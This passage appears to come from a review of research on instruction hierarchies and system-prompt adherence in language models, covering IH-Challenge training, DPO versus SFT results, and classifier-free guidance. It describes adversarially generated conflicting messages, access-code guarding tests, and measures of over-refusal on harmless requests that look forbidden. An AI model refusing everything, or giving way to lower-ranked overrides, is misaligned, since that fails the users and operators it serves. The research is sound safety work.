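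Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy as a procedure. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and C_i the set that satisfies the instructions of role i. Taking the roles in order of authority,

B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i if any response is in both sets, and B_i = B_(i−1) otherwise.

Suppose the operator asks for drug doses in the prompt. If a nurse wants the answer in French, the model should give the doses in French, because one response can satisfy both instructions. If she asks the model to leave out the doses, it should ignore her request.

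Training teaches a model to judge a message's authority by its source. Chat software labels each message with the sender's role, and a trained model can treat a user's claim to be the operator as a claim made by a user. A prompt could explain the same convention, but the model would have to keep following it despite everything that came later.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning on tasks in which a lower-ranked message conflicts with a higher-ranked one. During training, another model kept writing new conflicting messages aimed at GPT-5-Mini's current weaknesses. A short program checked whether each response obeyed the higher-ranked instruction. Some tasks contained harmless requests that only looked forbidden, so that GPT-5-Mini could not succeed by refusing everything.

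Average performance on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. The table shows some of the separate results, with higher scores being better.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between system and user | 84 | 95 |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 83 | 95 |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86 | 86 |
| Harmless requests that look forbidden | 79 | 100 |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71 | 66 |
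| Score for response style, based on user preferences | 46 | 40 |

The rewards for the conflict tasks used no preference judgments, so a model can learn at least the checkable part of respecting authority from rewards computed by a program. But the model had already been through OpenAI's post-training, and its earlier preference training may have helped. The drop in the last two rows suggests that respecting authority and pleasing users are partly separate aims. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) also uses automatically checked rewards, and prompts the model to reason about how the user's request relates to the system prompt before answering.

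Post-training does not automatically teach a model which instructions take priority. Mu and colleagues found that DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, often failed to follow system prompts, which it received with no marker separating them from the conversation. They also wrote a system prompt for an adventure game with up to 20 non-conflicting if-then rules. As they added rules, the success rate of all five commercial models they tested fell towards zero. Real system prompts in their collection had about five such rules on average. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may cope with more.

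### When the system prompt is wrong about the user

Ranking instructions does not help when a user supplies evidence instead of an instruction. The nurse's daughter asks a question that is compatible with the system prompt, so the procedure would give her a drug dose without advising her to see a doctor.

A small exploratory experiment created mismatches of this kind. The system prompt described one sort of user, such as a young child, a novice cook or someone with basic English. A language model playing the user then wrote like someone quite different, ideally without saying so. Llama 3.3 70B mostly kept to the system prompt. DeepSeek v4 Pro, which writes out its reasoning, behaved inconsistently:

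- In some conversations it noticed that a message seemed too complex for the described user, but did not change its view of who was writing.
- In others it recognised the mismatch and reasoned its way back to its instructions. It explained investments and maternity leave through children's analogies to someone who was plainly an adult.
- In others it set the description aside and adapted to the user.

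The model adapted mainly to mismatches in expertise, and not to those in age or command of English. This may be because a question's difficulty indicates how basic or advanced the answer should be, whereas a question about pensions includes no instruction to stop writing for a child.

The experiment is more an illustration than a measurement. It ran each scenario once per setting, DeepSeek completed only 7 of the 16, and the models that played and judged the conversations often confused hints with explicit requests. It also included no base or SFT-only models.

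Keeping to the system prompt is sometimes right. The operator of a children's website may want simple, safe answers for everyone, because a child can sound like an adult. But an operator who tells the model to give nurses dosage information would surely want it to stop if a child seemed to be using it. The two prompts could be worded equally firmly, so the model has to infer what each operator would want. Training it to obey the higher-ranked message more reliably does not teach it to make that inference.

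### Preference pairs or demonstrations

Mu and colleagues compared SFT with preference training for following system prompts, using four tests. The distractor test fills the conversation with worked examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, to draw the model away from its instructions. The handwritten test contains user requests that fit or conflict with the system prompt. Of the other two, one requires the model to uphold the rules of a game or security task, and the other requires it to guard an access code. The table gives the percentage of tests passed.

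| Model | Distractors | Handwritten | Rules | Access code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B base, after SFT | 24.6 | 46.0 | 72.9 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3 8B base, after SFT and DPO | 66.7 | 64.9 | 72.7 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as released | 61.9 | 47.3 | 54.9 | 55.5 |
| The same, after more SFT | 29.2 | 50.6 | 78.7 | 77.1 |
| The same, after DPO | 83.3 | 72.0 | 58.0 | 46.9 |
| The same, after more SFT and DPO | 81.0 | 66.9 | 83.2 | 78.5 |

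DPO helped most with staying on task despite distractors, while SFT helped most with upholding rules and guarding the access code. Further SFT halved the released Llama's score on the distractor test. DPO also raised distractor scores in three other base models, by 23 to 43 percentage points. But it lowered OLMo 2's score on rules from 76.9 to 69.5 percent, and Qwen 2.5's score on the access code from 63.9 to 54.9 percent.

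The preference pairs suit this purpose unusually well. In about a third of them, the rejected response answers the same question but follows a different system prompt, so its only fault may be that it doesn't fit the context. In another third, the preferred response came from GPT-4o and was already in the SFT data, and DPO added a worse response from a small Mistral model. This is good evidence that comparing responses can teach a model something about context that it had not learned from imitation alone, but it is not conclusive, because Mu and colleagues did not give the SFT model an equal amount of further SFT on the preferred responses.

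The preference pairs alone were not enough either. SimPO, a preference method that omits DPO's comparison to a starting model, used the same pairs but raised Llama 3's distractor score only from 24.6 to 28.4 percent. SimPO became unstable at DPO's learning rate, so Mu and colleagues used a lower one, which may explain part of the difference from DPO's result.

Some of the gain is available without changing any weights. *Classifier-free guidance* runs the model with and without its system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two sets of token scores:

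s = s_without + γ(s_with − s_without)

When γ is 1, the model responds to the prompt as usual. A higher γ multiplies the system prompt's effect on the log-odds of each token. Guidance raised the released Llama's distractor score from 61.9 to 78.8 percent, close to the 83.3 percent it reached with DPO. Mu and colleagues suggest that guidance amplifies a mechanism already in the model, which fits the view that training makes existing abilities easier to reach. But this Llama had been through Meta's post-training, so the mechanism may not come from pretraining.

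*SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) combines a similar signal with a small scoring network trained on preference pairs, while the language model stays frozen. This improved adherence to system prompts compared with prompting alone. Preference data can therefore improve steadiness without changing the language model, though such a system still depends on preference training.

SFT after a preference stage can make a model's behaviour steadier. Maiya and colleagues first trained their personas with DPO, then with SFT on text in which the resulting models described themselves or talked to copies of themselves. To test the personas, they let the original model answer a question as it normally would, then had the trained model continue after "Tell me more". They scored how well a classifier could recognise the persona in the second answer, where 1 is perfect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.79 after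 DPO and 0.95 after SFT, and the other two models improved similarly. They did not test SFT without DPO, and the SFT text came from models that DPO had already changed, so the result does not show that SFT alone could produce the same steadiness.
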